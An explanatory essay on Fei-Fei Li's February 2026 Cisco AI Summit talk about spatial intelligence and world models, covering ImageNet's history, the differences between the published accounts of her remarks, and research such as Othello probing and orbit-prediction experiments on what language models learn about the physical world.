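# Fei-Fei Li's February 2026 Cisco talk: does AI that is fluent in language understand the physical world?

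## Background: Fei-Fei Li, World Labs and the idea of a world model

Spatial intelligence is the ability to understand, reason about, move through and interact with three-dimensional space as it changes over time. People rely on it to park a car, cross a crowded pavement or pour coffee half asleep. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li has argued since 2024 that AI needs it. On February 3, 2026, at an event held by the networking company Cisco, she said that AI systems fluent in language reason well in text but still lack a reliable understanding of the physical world. Her claim rests on a distinction between models of language and models of the world, which is hard to draw precisely.

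### Li and ImageNet

According to *Fei-Fei Li* (2023), a profile by Stanford HAI, the university institute she then co-directed, Li came to New Jersey from China as a teenager, went to Princeton on a full scholarship, and moved from physics towards computer vision during her doctorate at the California Institute of Technology. Computer vision is the branch of AI that extracts information from images. In that field, Li is known mainly for ImageNet, a collection of 15 million labelled photographs that she and her collaborators began building in the 2000s.

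Programs of that time recognised objects mostly with templates that researchers designed by hand, and the most popular collection of test images covered only twenty kinds of object. Most researchers were working on better algorithms. In *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* (2022), Li and Krishna describe their attention to data as "fairly contrarian". They assumed that even the best algorithm would fail on new images if its training images did not reflect the real world. So the team took thousands of categories from WordNet, a database of English vocabulary, and searched the internet for pictures to fill them. A plain search for a dog breed brings up clean, centred portraits, so they also searched for phrases like "German shepherd in the kitchen". Between 2007 and 2009 they hired about fifty thousand people through Amazon's crowdsourcing service to label the images and check the labels.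 The resulting dataset had 21,841 categories.

From 2010 the team ran a yearly competition on part of the collection. It served as a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Every entrant trained a program on the same images and then tested it on labelling new ones. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won by a wide margin. It learned its visual features from the examples, whereas older programs used features that people had written. Li and Krishna describe its lead over the runner-up as 41 percent in accuracy, but the figure fits the relative drop in errors. The right label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses on about 15 percent of the images, against about 26 percent for the runner-up. Neural networks were decades old by then, but large labelled collections and fast graphics chips were newer. The combination of all three led much of the field to switch to neural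 networks within about a year.

Li has argued once before, against prevailing opinion, that AI lacked a certain kind of data, and she was right. Her similar claim now deserves a hearing, but the precedent gives it only limited support. It shows that suitable data can allow progress on a problem where clever algorithms had stalled, not which data a new problem needs. Anyone who expects huge quantities of text and video to be enough can cite the same history.

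The competition ended in 2017, after the best programs had reached 97.3 percent accuracy, compared with about 95 percent for people. A program that beats people at this task can label a cup, but it doesn't predict whether the cup is about to fall. Li discussed this gap in her 2024 TED talk, *With Spatial Intelligence, AI Will Understand The Real World*. She showed the audience a picture of a glass, a table and a cat, and pointed out that viewers could predict what would happen next and felt an urge to do something about it. She described spatial intelligence as the link between perception and action.

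In early 2024 she had founded a company, World Labs, with Justin Johnson, Christoph Lassner and Ben Mildenhall, to build models with this ability. Its first product, Marble, generates three-dimensional scenes. The chipmaker AMD has since bought the company for $8.2 billion in a deal that closed in November 2026, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026). Li is now AMD's chief scientist, but at the time of the Cisco talk she was still chief executive of World Labs, so she was describing a shortcoming that her own company proposed to fix.

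### What a language model predicts

Suppose someone nudges a cup towards the edge of a table. An observer could describe what is happening, picture it, predict where the cup will end up, or catch it. These are different tasks, and AI systems differ in which ones they do.

A language model is an AI system trained to predict text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given all the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, written P(next token | earlier tokens). In training, the penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous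 amount of text. Further training turns the model into a chatbot.

A model trained this way is more likely to continue "the cup slid off the table and" with "smashed" or "fell" than with "sang". It has learned something about cups from text about them. It can also do the physics if someone supplies the numbers. A sliding cup travels a distance of v²/(2μg) before friction stops it, where v is its initial speed, μ is the coefficient of friction between cup and table, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If μ is 0.3, a cup moving at half a metre per second stops after about 4 centimetres. At one metre per second it needs about 17 centimetres, so it will fall if the edge is 10 centimetres away.

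Working out that sum is a task in text. Judging the speed, the distance and the slipperiness of the table at a glance is a different skill, and it has to be done quickly, because a cup falling from a table 75 centimetres high reaches the floor in just under 0.4 seconds. Li's complaint is about this second skill. In *From Words to Worlds*, an essay of November 2025, Li called language models "wordsmiths in the dark".

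A multimodal model is a language model that also takes in images, video or sound. In a common design, the software cuts a picture into small squares, converts each square into numbers in the same form as those for a text token, and puts them in one sequence with the words. Such a model can take a photograph of the table and answer a question about how near the cup is to the edge. In the same essay, Li objected that most multimodal models and video generators (models that produce moving pictures from text or images) turn their data into one- or two-dimensional sequences, which makes easy spatial tasks needlessly hard. Her example is counting the different chairs in a short video. When the camera pans away from a chair and back again, the model has to work out that two parts of the sequence show the same chair. Her suggestion for research is that tokens and memory with a three-dimensional layout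 may help.

### What a world model predicts

A world model represents an environment and predicts how it will look or change, including in response to actions. The idea is older than the field of AI. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality in their heads and try out actions on it before they act. According to *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford policy brief which Li co-wrote, AI researchers took up the idea in the 1960s, but for decades their systems worked only in narrow settings with explicit rules, and researchers began using neural networks for world models around 1990. *From language models to world models*, by the French data-protection regulator, the CNIL, dates the first of the current world models to 2018, when David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a network to predict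 the next moments of simple video games. In one of the games, a program learned to play entirely inside those predictions before it tried the real game.

The technical meaning of "world model" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error. Li sets it out in World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026). An agent, such as a person, robot or piece of software, takes an action that changes the state of the world, a complete description of every object and its position, speed and properties. The agent can't access the state directly, so it chooses its next action from observations, such as camera images, that show part of the state. The core of a world model is P(next state | state, action), the probability of a next state given the current state and the action. For the cup, the state includes its weight and speed and the friction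 under it. The observation is a picture in which the far side of the cup is out of sight. The action is a push or a hand in the way, and the model has to forecast a different result for each.

That last condition is the main difference between the two kinds of model. Oreskovic (2026), in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li*, distinguishes them by training data instead, with language models trained on text and world models on material such as video. This is fair as a first approximation, but multimodal models train on pictures and video too. It is more useful to ask what a system predicts, and whether an action can change the prediction. Even this distinction is not sharp, because a chatbot asked what will happen if someone pushes the cup harder will give a forecast, in words, that depends on the action. Li notes that people apply the term "world model" to a language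 model that improvises a playable game.

Training also differs. A language model can learn by predicting the next word because the text contains the right answer. Video likewise contains the next frame, but footage of a falling cup rarely includes a record of how hard somebody pushed it. In November 2025, Li listed a training task as simple as next-token prediction among the things world-model researchers still needed to find.

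In the *Taxonomy* essay, Li sorts world models by their output. Renderers, which include video generators, produce images for people to look at. Simulators produce the state of the world. Planners produce actions; they include vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. Her scheme doesn't include language models, but the cup example applies to them as well as to her three types.

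| Task | Kind of system | Output | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the cup | Language or multimodal model | Words | The description is true |
| Picture it sliding | Renderer | Images | It looks convincing |
| Predict its path | Simulator | Position, speed and shape over time | The real cup does the same |
| Catch it | Planner | Movements of a hand | The cup never reaches the floor |

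Roboticists call catching the cup manipulation, which means handling objects by touching, gripping and moving them. Li holds that the three kinds of world model rest on the same body of knowledge, so a model that understood the cup could draw it from any side, work out what a push would do, and plan how a hand should pick it up. This is a conjecture about future systems. She writes in the same essay that present renderers have no explicit understanding of three-dimensional structure, so a generated city may look flawless from the air but fall apart when someone tries to drive through it. A good picture of a falling cup is therefore weak evidence that the system that made it could predict the fall.

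She also calls simulation the linchpin and says both pictures and actions can follow from it. A month later, she, Zhang and other colleagues were more guarded. They wrote that explicit simulation may be an important path to physical validity but is not the only one, because some recent models learn to plan directly from how scenes change on video, without a simulator.

### Depth, time and consistency

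A 3D scene has width, height and depth. Researchers say 4D when they add time, so that the model covers how things move as well as where they are. A photograph has only two dimensions and loses depth. An object's size in a picture is proportional to its real size divided by its distance from the camera, so a cup 8 centimetres tall at one metre and a cup 16 centimetres tall at two metres appear the same size. People tell them apart by using both eyes, moving their heads and knowing how big cups usually are. A model that works from a single image has to rely on knowledge of typical sizes or on other clues in the scene.

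Geometric consistency means that objects keep their shape, size and place when the viewpoint changes or the viewer returns. If the handle of the cup jumps from left to right while the camera circles the table, the scene is not consistent. Video generators are prone to this error because they produce frame after frame with no guarantee of a stable scene behind them. One remedy is to store the scene itself, which keeps the handle in place. It can be stored, for instance, as Gaussian splats, which are many small, soft, coloured blobs at fixed positions that a program can draw from any viewpoint. But the blobs by themselves have no weight, so a cup made of them can hang in the air beyond the table edge and still look consistent from every side. A system can have geometric consistency without physics, or the reverse. Zhang and colleagues propose a test that requires more than fixed geometry. An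 agent moves an object, leaves the scene and comes back, and the object must be where the agent left it.

A simulation is a computed environment in which people can train or test a machine without touching the real world. A robot can drop a simulated cup a million times, and no real cup breaks. In a conventional simulation, specialists enter the shapes, weights and friction by hand, and a program called a physics engine advances the scene in tiny time steps, checking for collisions. Building each environment this way is slow, and a world model could instead generate new ones from data. Engineers can also copy a real room into simulation, train or test a robot there and then run it in the real room, a procedure called real-to-sim-to-real. These methods work only if the simulation is accurate in the ways that matter for the task. Li warns in the *Taxonomy* essay that generated objects can look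 correct but have the wrong scale, or surfaces that pass through each other. A robot that practises on a cup generated at twice its true size, for example, learns the wrong grip.

The laboratories disagree about how to get a world model. According to Quanta Magazine, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are betting that one will form by itself inside a large network, given enough video, 3D simulation and other non-text data. Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta and now at the startup AMI Labs, thinks it requires an entirely new design that does not work by generating its data. Li wants a model that can output an explicit state of the world, which people and programs can inspect. If Google DeepMind and OpenAI are right, the general-purpose models that Li criticised at Cisco will themselves close the gap she described.

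## The talk of February 3, 2026: what Li said and how it was recorded

Li described that gap in a conversation of about twenty minutes onstage in San Francisco. The few written accounts mostly paraphrase her, and they differ on points that affect which claims can fairly be attributed to her.

### The event and its host

Li spoke at Cisco's second annual AI Summit. Cisco (2026) had announced a day of onstage conversations, free to watch online, with speakers including Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Marc Andreessen. On its event page, *The builders of the AI economy*, Cisco promised that the conversations would be live and unscripted. It later reported on its blog that more than 120 executives attended in person and over 18 million people watched the livestream. Sessions ran about twenty minutes each, according to theCUBE Research's *Cisco AI Summit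 2026* (2026), a report by an analyst who attended. Jeetu Patel, Cisco's president and chief product officer, interviewed Li in a session titled "3D & AI".

Patel had interviewed Li before, in a session with a confusingly similar title. Cisco's page for that session, *AI & 3D*, is undated and gives Patel's earlier job title, executive vice president. The session was part of Cisco's first summit, in January 2025. Cisco advertised it as a discussion of 3D modelling and immersive environments in industries from manufacturing to entertainment. The 2026 conversation was more about machines that act in the physical world.

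Between the two conversations, on November 20, 2025, Cisco (2025) announced that its venture capital arm was investing in Li's company, World Labs, but did not give the amount. Patel said in the announcement that AI's next great platform "will be built around spatial intelligence", and Li called Cisco's infrastructure "a critical enabler for the next generation of AI". So when Patel interviewed Li in February, he had already publicly endorsed her thesis, and his employer stood to gain if investors believed it. World Labs announced a $1 billion funding round 15 days after the talk.

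This doesn't make her claims wrong, but it made hard questions less likely, such as how she knew that the general-purpose models were not catching up. Li had a commercial reason to say that language models lack something World Labs was building. She had no such reason to call her own product early and limited, or to tell a room full of potential customers that general-purpose robots would take decades, so those remarks deserve more weight.

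### Her words and the reporters' words

Cisco put the video of the session online. The video's page, *3D & AI*, has a biography of Li and a short blurb about trust and human values, but no transcript. Anyone quoting her from print therefore relies on what a few writers chose to write down.

PYMNTS's *Fei-Fei Li Says AI Progress Now Depends on Physical Context* is the fullest account, but it quotes Li directly only twice. In one quotation, she warns about timescales: "Just because the North Star is clear doesn't mean the journey is short." That sounds like Li, who has used "North Star" for a guiding research goal in several of her writings. The other is her main statement about spatial intelligence. The rest is the outlet's wording, including the headline's phrase "physical context," which appears once more in the text, in a sentence about mental health research.

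The statement that systems which reason well in text still lack a reliable understanding of the physical world is also a summary by PYMNTS. The outlet attributes the argument to Li, and the rest of the record agrees with it, so it is fair to treat it as her position, but the exact wording may not be hers. This matters most for the word "reliable". A model that judges distances correctly nine times out of ten understands something about space. But if a robot's task requires twenty such judgements in a row, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all of them right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. Whether such a model counts as a failure depends on how reliable it needs to be, and none of the accounts reports Li specifying a standard.

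PYMNTS also makes several assertions without attributing them to anyone, so they may or may not be Li's views. One is that people can't rely on AI to guide decisions in fields such as robotics, healthcare and logistics unless it can model space and physical causes. Another is that spatial AI will first be useful in well-defined settings where errors are manageable.

Li's main statement was published in a short and a long version. Both describe being able to make sense of, reason about, move through and act in "the real 3D, 4D physical world". The PYMNTS version ends by calling this ability "the foundation", while the version in Cisco's recap continues with "as foundational as language intelligence". The analyst Zeus Kerravala, in SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts* (2026), omits the middle of the sentence and also ends at "the foundation".

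The missing words change the meaning. The short version could be read as saying that all intelligence, including language, rests on spatial intelligence. That would make it hard to explain how models without this foundation write working software and prove theorems. The long version puts language and spatial intelligence on the same level, so a system can be excellent at one and poor at the other, as Li reportedly said of current AI. The long version is also more likely to be what she said. Reporters often shorten quotes, and the marketing executive who wrote Cisco's recap is unlikely to have added words that made her claim more modest.

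The same recap also paraphrases Li as arguing that perception is *more* foundational than language. Kerravala's report suggests how both claims could be true. One of his takeaways from her session is that language is only about 500,000 years old, while perception has been evolving for more than 1.5 billion years. The second figure is doubtful, since Li's November 2025 essay dates the first glimmers of spatial intelligence in animals to almost half a billion years ago, but perception came first either way. It can be more foundational in the sense that it came first, and equally foundational in the sense that an intelligent being needs both. The evolutionary order is weak evidence about engineering, though, because chatbots acquired language without first developing perception as animals did.

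TheCUBE Research prints a smoother quotation: "World models are essential because intelligence isn't just about language or pattern matching". It goes on to describe intelligence as understanding how the world works and how actions lead to outcomes. No other account of the session has this sentence, and it reads more like written prose than speech. The same article quotes Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, as saying that people will have to adapt their work to AI agents. Cisco's recap quotes a differently worded version of the remark and attributes it to Dylan Field of the design company Figma, but a session-by-session summary from Cisco's newsroom lists the point under Levie. Either both men said it or somebody at Cisco credited the wrong speaker. In both cases, quotation marks in the coverage of this summit don't guarantee exact words, so theCUBE's sentence is better evidence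 of what Li talked about than of how she phrased it.

The accounts are also not all independent of Cisco or of one another. Two come from Cisco, which hosted the summit. SiliconANGLE and theCUBE Research have the same parent company, and a second article from theCUBE Research opens by calling the summit "a gift to the industry". Neither PYMNTS nor SiliconANGLE mentions that Cisco had invested in World Labs. The most sceptical report on the day is Brinkmann and Söldner's *Cisco AI Summit*, for the German technology site heise. They found "plenty of wishful thinking" and noticed that speakers hardly mentioned hallucination, the tendency of AI systems to produce plausible falsehoods. They name Li as one of the attractions but report nothing she said, so no published account of her session compares her claims with contrary evidence.

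### Six claims

Six claims emerge from the accounts with reasonable clarity.

1. AI systems that are fluent in text lack a reliable understanding of the physical world. According to PYMNTS, Li linked this to a change in how people use AI. As systems move from analysis to carrying out tasks, their weaknesses have less to do with reasoning in text and more to do with acting in physical surroundings. TheCUBE Research has her warning that AI without a grounding in reality may remain "powerful but brittle".

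2. The ability to produce convincing images is not spatial understanding. Only PYMNTS reports this in any detail. Li said that many models generate persuasive pictures or video without keeping them consistent over time or from different viewpoints. A spatial model has to preserve the structure of a scene, so that a user can move through it, interact with it and get the same result again. She said that Marble differs from video models because it maintains geometric consistency.

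3. Data about the physical world limits progress more than computing scale does. Text is plentiful and standardised, and physical data is neither. Developers of world models therefore combine images and video from the internet with simulated data and careful recordings of real places and actions. Li compared this to the years that self-driving car companies spent collecting real and simulated driving data.

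4. General-purpose robots are a long way off and are harder to build than self-driving cars. A car keeps to constrained surfaces and tries to touch nothing. A robot has to handle objects in three dimensions without damaging them, and Li described both manipulation and dexterity as unsolved.

5. The early uses of spatial AI lie in games, film production, architecture and design, robot training and mental health research. What they have in common is that trying something out in a generated environment is cheaper or safer than building or visiting a real one.

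6. People must keep their agency, meaning their ability to make their own choices and stay in control. PYMNTS doesn't mention this part of the conversation, but Cisco's newsroom summary and the second article from theCUBE Research both do. The latter adds that Li regarded privacy, ethical design and the use of data only with permission as minimum requirements.

According to Kerravala, Li made a seventh and much larger claim, that AI cannot reach general intelligence without world models that understand 3D space, causality and gravity. The other writers don't report it. The claim would be very hard to test, because people disagree about what counts as general intelligence.

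The accounts differ in how strongly they state the third claim. TheCUBE's second article has the firmest version, in which Li holds that model size will not be what limits progress. PYMNTS concludes more cautiously that data, accurate simulation and specialist knowledge "may matter as much as parameter counts", parameters being the adjustable numbers inside a model. It also reports that today's spatial models are smaller than the leading language models and are trained with less computing power. If spatial models have had less data as well as less computation, one can't tell from their shortcomings which of the two they need more. To find out, a developer would have to increase one while holding the other fixed, and Li does not describe such an experiment in any of the accounts.

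According to Cisco's recap, Li predicted "a decades-long journey" for robots, much like that of self-driving cars. Kerravala agrees that robots are the harder problem, but writes that realistic synthetic data will speed up physical AI "faster than we think". That forecast is probably his own, since he doesn't attribute it to Li and it fits badly with her remark about the North Star.

The accounts differ most over mental health. PYMNTS writes that clinical researchers have shown interest in generated environments because physical surroundings matter in their work and are difficult to control. Cisco's recap raises the possibility of "revolutionizing psychiatric care". PYMNTS's more modest version is better supported. Li had discussed the same use on Lenny Rachitsky's podcast in November 2025, and *The Godmother of AI on jobs, robots*, a summary of that episode, describes it as research in which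 psychiatric patients respond to immersive scenes. Using such scenes as a treatment would require separate clinical trials.

Li had already made most of the talk's points on the podcast. *Dr. Fei Fei Li on World Models*, a set of notes on the same interview, records the contrast between cars that avoid contact and robots that must make it. The summary lists film, games and robot simulation among the uses of Marble. It also includes an argument about robots that is missing from the accounts of the Cisco session. Many AI researchers accept the "bitter lesson", the observation that simple methods with more data tend to beat clever ones with less. Li doubted that this alone would work for robots, because varied recordings of actions in 3D are hard to obtain and a robot needs a working body and a ready market as well as a good model. The need for a body and a market strengthens the fourth claim,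 because it is a reason for delay that would remain even if the data shortage ended.

So the talk restated a settled position without evidence. Li cites no benchmark score or experiment in any of the accounts. Her writing does contain claims that a measurement could contradict.

### The essay of November 2025

Li published *From Words to Worlds* about three months before the talk. In it, she argues that people use spatial intelligence even when they think about abstract subjects, and she calls it "the scaffolding upon which our cognition is built". One of her examples is Eratosthenes, who worked out the Earth's circumference from the angle of a shadow in Alexandria at a moment when the sun cast none in Syene. Another is the discovery of the structure of DNA, for which Watson and Crick moved pieces of a metal model around until they fitted.

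She then defines a world model by three capabilities. It must generate worlds that are consistent in appearance, geometry and physics. It must accept many kinds of input, such as images, depth maps, text, gestures and actions. And, as in the technical definition, it must output the next state of the world when given an action. A program that turns a sentence into a beautiful room meets part of the first requirement, but it fails the third if nothing in the room responds when a user pushes it.

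In the essay, Li also criticises current AI much more bluntly than in any of the accounts of the Cisco talk. She writes that the leading multimodal models "rarely perform better than chance on estimating distance, orientation, and size", or on mentally rotating objects. She adds that they cannot navigate mazes, recognise shortcuts or predict basic physics, and that generated videos often lose coherence after a few seconds.

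"Better than chance" has an exact meaning when a test offers a fixed choice of answers. With four options per question, a guesser gets 25 percent right on average. On a test of 100 questions, the standard deviation of a guesser's score is √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.3 questions. Fewer than one guesser in thirty would get 34 or more right, so a model with that score would probably have some real ability. When a model can answer with any number, as when estimating how many metres away a chair is, there is no natural chance level, so the testers have to choose a comparison, such as a program that always answers with the typical distance. Li does not name a model, benchmark or question format in her sentence, so her claim could be true of one test and false of another.

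Ordinary test results can still refute the essay's claim, but the version Li gave at Cisco is much harder to refute. A model that answered 60 percent of four-option questions about distance correctly would contradict the essay on that task, because chance is 25 percent. It would be consistent with the talk, because nobody would let a robot carry hot soup on the strength of that score. Evidence that the essay was too harsh, or that models have improved since, would therefore not refute the talk's claim unless it showed that models were accurate enough to act on. For the same reason, the talk tells a listener less about what present models can do.

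Her view of video softened in the same way. A generator that stays coherent for several minutes would refute the remark about a few seconds, but in February she distinguished a convincing picture from a stable scene without setting a time limit.

She also wrote that AI without spatial intelligence "cannot effectively drive our cars". At the time, Waymo's driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities. Li could answer that such cars have narrow spatial intelligence, but she would then be conceding that engineers can produce the ability for one well-defined job without a general world model. At Cisco she was more careful, and cited self-driving as an example of years of data collection leading to limited commercial use.

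Li was less optimistic about robotics in the talk than in her November essay. The essay called robotics "an ambitious mid-term horizon", after creative tools and before the more distant uses in science. In February, according to Cisco, she described it as a matter of decades. The two statements may refer to different machines, since a robot that sorts parcels could arrive long before one that can do any household chore. But someone who had read only the essay would have expected useful robots sooner than the talk suggested.

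The other subject is data. In the essay, Li's "promising news" is that huge collections of images and videos already exist online. The difficulty is writing algorithms that can extract spatial information from flat pictures, and she hoped for architectures that could learn from this material on the scale that language models learn from text. She called data scarce only for robots. PYMNTS presents scarcity as the main reason that spatial AI as a whole will develop more slowly than language models did. Better algorithms and more computing power might be enough if the videos already contain the needed information, but somebody has to measure whatever they lack, such as the force of a push or a grip. The talk as PYMNTS reports it leans towards missing data as the main problem, though the hybrid approach Li described there leaves room for both explanations.

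The parts about people hardly changed. In the essay, Li insists that AI must respect "the agency and dignity of people" and add to human abilities without replacing them. Her example is a home robot that helps an elderly person cook without taking away their independence or their enjoyment of cooking. Li's principle is about how people ought to design and use machines, so no benchmark could prove it false, though one can still ask whether a particular product follows it.

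Since the talk, journalists have reported Li describing the division between language models and other systems in both milder and harsher terms. In November 2026 she appeared at a robotics conference with Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD. According to *547亿元收购后首次同台！李飞飞对话苏姿丰，详解统一世界模型Atlas* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, she said there that the leading language and vision-language models and more specialised models each have their strengths. Less than a month later, another Chinese outlet, 钛媒体, reported in the headline of *AI教母”李飞飞再泼冷水* that she had declared that language models alone will never produce real robots. That is compatible with what she said at Cisco, but "never" is a much stronger word than any that the accounts of the February talk attribute to her.

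## Theory and data: can physical understanding be learned from text and pictures?

Li's main argument that robots need more than a language model is about training data. She explained it most fully on Lenny's Podcast (2025), about three months before the Cisco talk, when Rachitsky asked her why the bitter lesson alone was unlikely to work for robots.

### Data that match the goal

A language model trains on words and produces words, so any page of text is an example of the desired output, and developers can download more. Li called this a "perfect setup" and said she was jealous of her colleagues in language research. A robot, however, has to produce movements in three dimensions. Web video, the closest thing to a large training set for this, contains pictures of movements but not the movements themselves. She concluded that developers have to add synthetic data and teleoperation data (recordings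 of a person steering a robot by remote control).

To copy a person picking up a cup in a video, a robot arm typically needs a target position for each of its six or seven joints, plus one for the gripper, many times a second. A program can approximate these positions by working out the hand's path in three dimensions from flat images, then converting it for a machine with a different shape. The grip force is harder to work out from video. Two fingers that each press on the cup with force N can hold it up only if 2μN ≥ mg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and m is the cup's mass. If μ is 0.5, an empty cup of 300 grams needs about 3 newtons from each finger, and the same cup filled to 600 grams needs about 6. If the cup is opaque, the two can look identical on video.

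This explains why a model that has seen only text and video can't run a robot arm without further training, but it doesn't show that the model misunderstands the scene. A tennis spectator who has never held a racket can predict where the ball will land. So the argument supports Li's claim that physical data limits progress more than her claim that fluent models lack physical understanding.

Li did extend the argument, saying that "even spatial intelligence is different" from language. The argument is weaker here, because a system that predicts video does have data that match its goal, since each prediction can be checked against the actual next frame. According to TMTPost's *Fei-Fei Li Lays Out Vision for Spatial Intelligence and Hybrid World Models*, Li accepts that next-frame prediction is powerful, since the world is continuous, but objects that it "collapses a 3D world into 2D frames".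 Her remark in the same interview that animals navigate extremely well without perfect 3D reconstruction counts against this objection, at least for navigation.

### The bitter lesson

In the short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power had beaten methods that rely on human knowledge, because computing keeps getting cheaper. In chess, researchers tried for years to program in an understanding of the game, but the machine that defeated the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go twenty years later, and speech recognition and computer vision have similar histories. Each time, built-in knowledge helped at first and pleased the researchers, but progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from scaling up search or learning.

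Li, who had built ImageNet on a similar belief, called this "a sweet lesson". But her version is about having more data, while Sutton wrote mainly about computation and mentioned large training sets only in passing.

The rules of chess and Go are known exactly, so a program can play against itself and turn extra computing power into extra experience. But nobody has exact rules for how a wet cup, a soft sponge or a tangled cable behaves, so a robot can't gain reliable experience from computing power alone. The shortage of robot data is therefore partly a shortage of good simulators, and Li told Rachitsky that she expects world models to help supply what is missing. She concluded that the bitter lesson "is still to be tested" in robotics.

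Sutton's essay counts more against Li's proposed designs than against her view of data. He warned researchers to stop looking for "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries" and to build in only general methods for discovering such things. Li's suggestion of tokens and memory with a three-dimensional layout looks like exactly what he warned against. Yet Sutton also noted that modern vision networks retain convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. This builds in the spatial assumption that a cup is a cup wherever it appears in the picture. Some built-in structure therefore remains in use, and the practical question is how much of it a model of the physical world needs.

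### What a model can learn from a list of moves

Researchers disagree about what a model learns if a developer adds no structure and trains it only to predict the next token. Some expect it to memorise which tokens tend to follow which. Others expect it to learn something about the world that produced the tokens, because that is the best way to predict them.

The best-known experiment supporting the second view uses the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. The colour of a disc can therefore depend on many earlier moves. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-type model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares in the order of play. They did not tell the model the rules, that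 there was a board, or which squares were neighbours.

After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To check whether it had memorised games, the team trained another copy without the games that began with one particular move of the four possible openings. That copy's error rate was only 0.02 percent.

They then used a probe, a small program that learns to read a chosen fact from a network's internal numbers, to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The probe was wrong about 1.7 percent of the time at the best layer of the trained model, compared with about 26 percent on an untrained model with the same design, so most of the information came from training. A simpler, linear probe did badly on both models.

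A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the last step was to test whether the model relied on this internal board. The researchers adjusted the internal numbers until the probe's output showed one disc as having changed colour, then let the model continue. Its new predictions fit the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions judged against the same board. The method worked even for positions that can't arise in legal play, where the average was 0.06. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

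Models trained on ordinary text also contain spatial information. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fed place names to Llama 2, a model without vision, and recorded its internal numbers at the last token of each name. They then fitted a linear formula, Ŷ = AŴ, to predict each place's latitude and longitude (Ŷ) from those numbers (A). Ŵ holds the weights that best reproduce the true coordinates, with a penalty on large weights. The formula correctly located places not used to fit it. Since a formula this simple can't supply much geographical information itself, the model must already hold something like a map. The same method also recovered dates. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) has since searched the smallest Llama 2 model for curved structures of this kind, using 17,381 places in the mainland United States and 29,503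 songs, books and films.

These results rule out the strongest sceptical view, that next-token prediction can never produce more than surface statistics, but they are far from showing that a chatbot understands a kitchen. An Othello board has 64 squares with three possible contents each, all determined by the list of moves, whereas text about a cup leaves out nearly everything about its position. A model's internal map of American cities helps it say that Denver is west of Chicago, but not whether a cup is within reach. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) also points out that the tasks in these studies are complex enough to make it hard to tell which feature of the data produces the internal map.

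### Orbits without gravity

On the podcast, Li proposed testing an AI by giving it all the modern data on the movements of celestial bodies and asking it for the equations that Newton found in the 17th century. "Today's AI cannot do that," she said. Four months earlier, researchers at Harvard and MIT had published a similar experiment.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token, so predicting an orbit became the same task as predicting the next word. The model was a 109-million-parameter transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

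Kepler could also predict orbits, using the fact that they are ellipses. Newton went further and explained them by a force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law explains falling apples and tides. The researchers reasoned that a model that had discovered this law should learn the idea of force from a few examples, since it could calculate the force from what it already knew.

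So they trained the orbit model a little further to output forces. First they gave it 1 percent of the true forces in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. Next they used a larger set of simulated systems. They applied symbolic regression, which searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to the model's output. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all of them nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), so gravity didn't depend on distance. As a control, they gave a very simple program the true masses, velocities and relative positions. The same search recovered Newton's law from that program's output all five times, which shows that the test could be passed.

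Vafa and his colleagues also tested three general-purpose chatbots, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet, with the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. The prompt mentioned a planet orbiting a sun but did not say that the numbers to predict were forces. Anyone who guessed this could have solved the problem from one example, because force times squared distance is constant along the orbit. Most of the models' answers were poor. The trial was small and the developers have since replaced these models, so we can infer little from it about those in use at the end of 2026.

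The team also applied its method to Othello, asking models trained on the game's moves to reconstruct the board. The reconstructions often contained mistakes but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board, so the models had learned enough of the board to predict legal moves. This partial knowledge also helped with another task. A transformer trained to say which colour had more discs was right 96 percent of the time if it had first learned to predict moves, and 75 percent if it had not. The choice between "world model" and "surface statistics" is therefore too crude. What a model learns depends on what its training task rewards, and that may not be enough for a task that requires knowing more.

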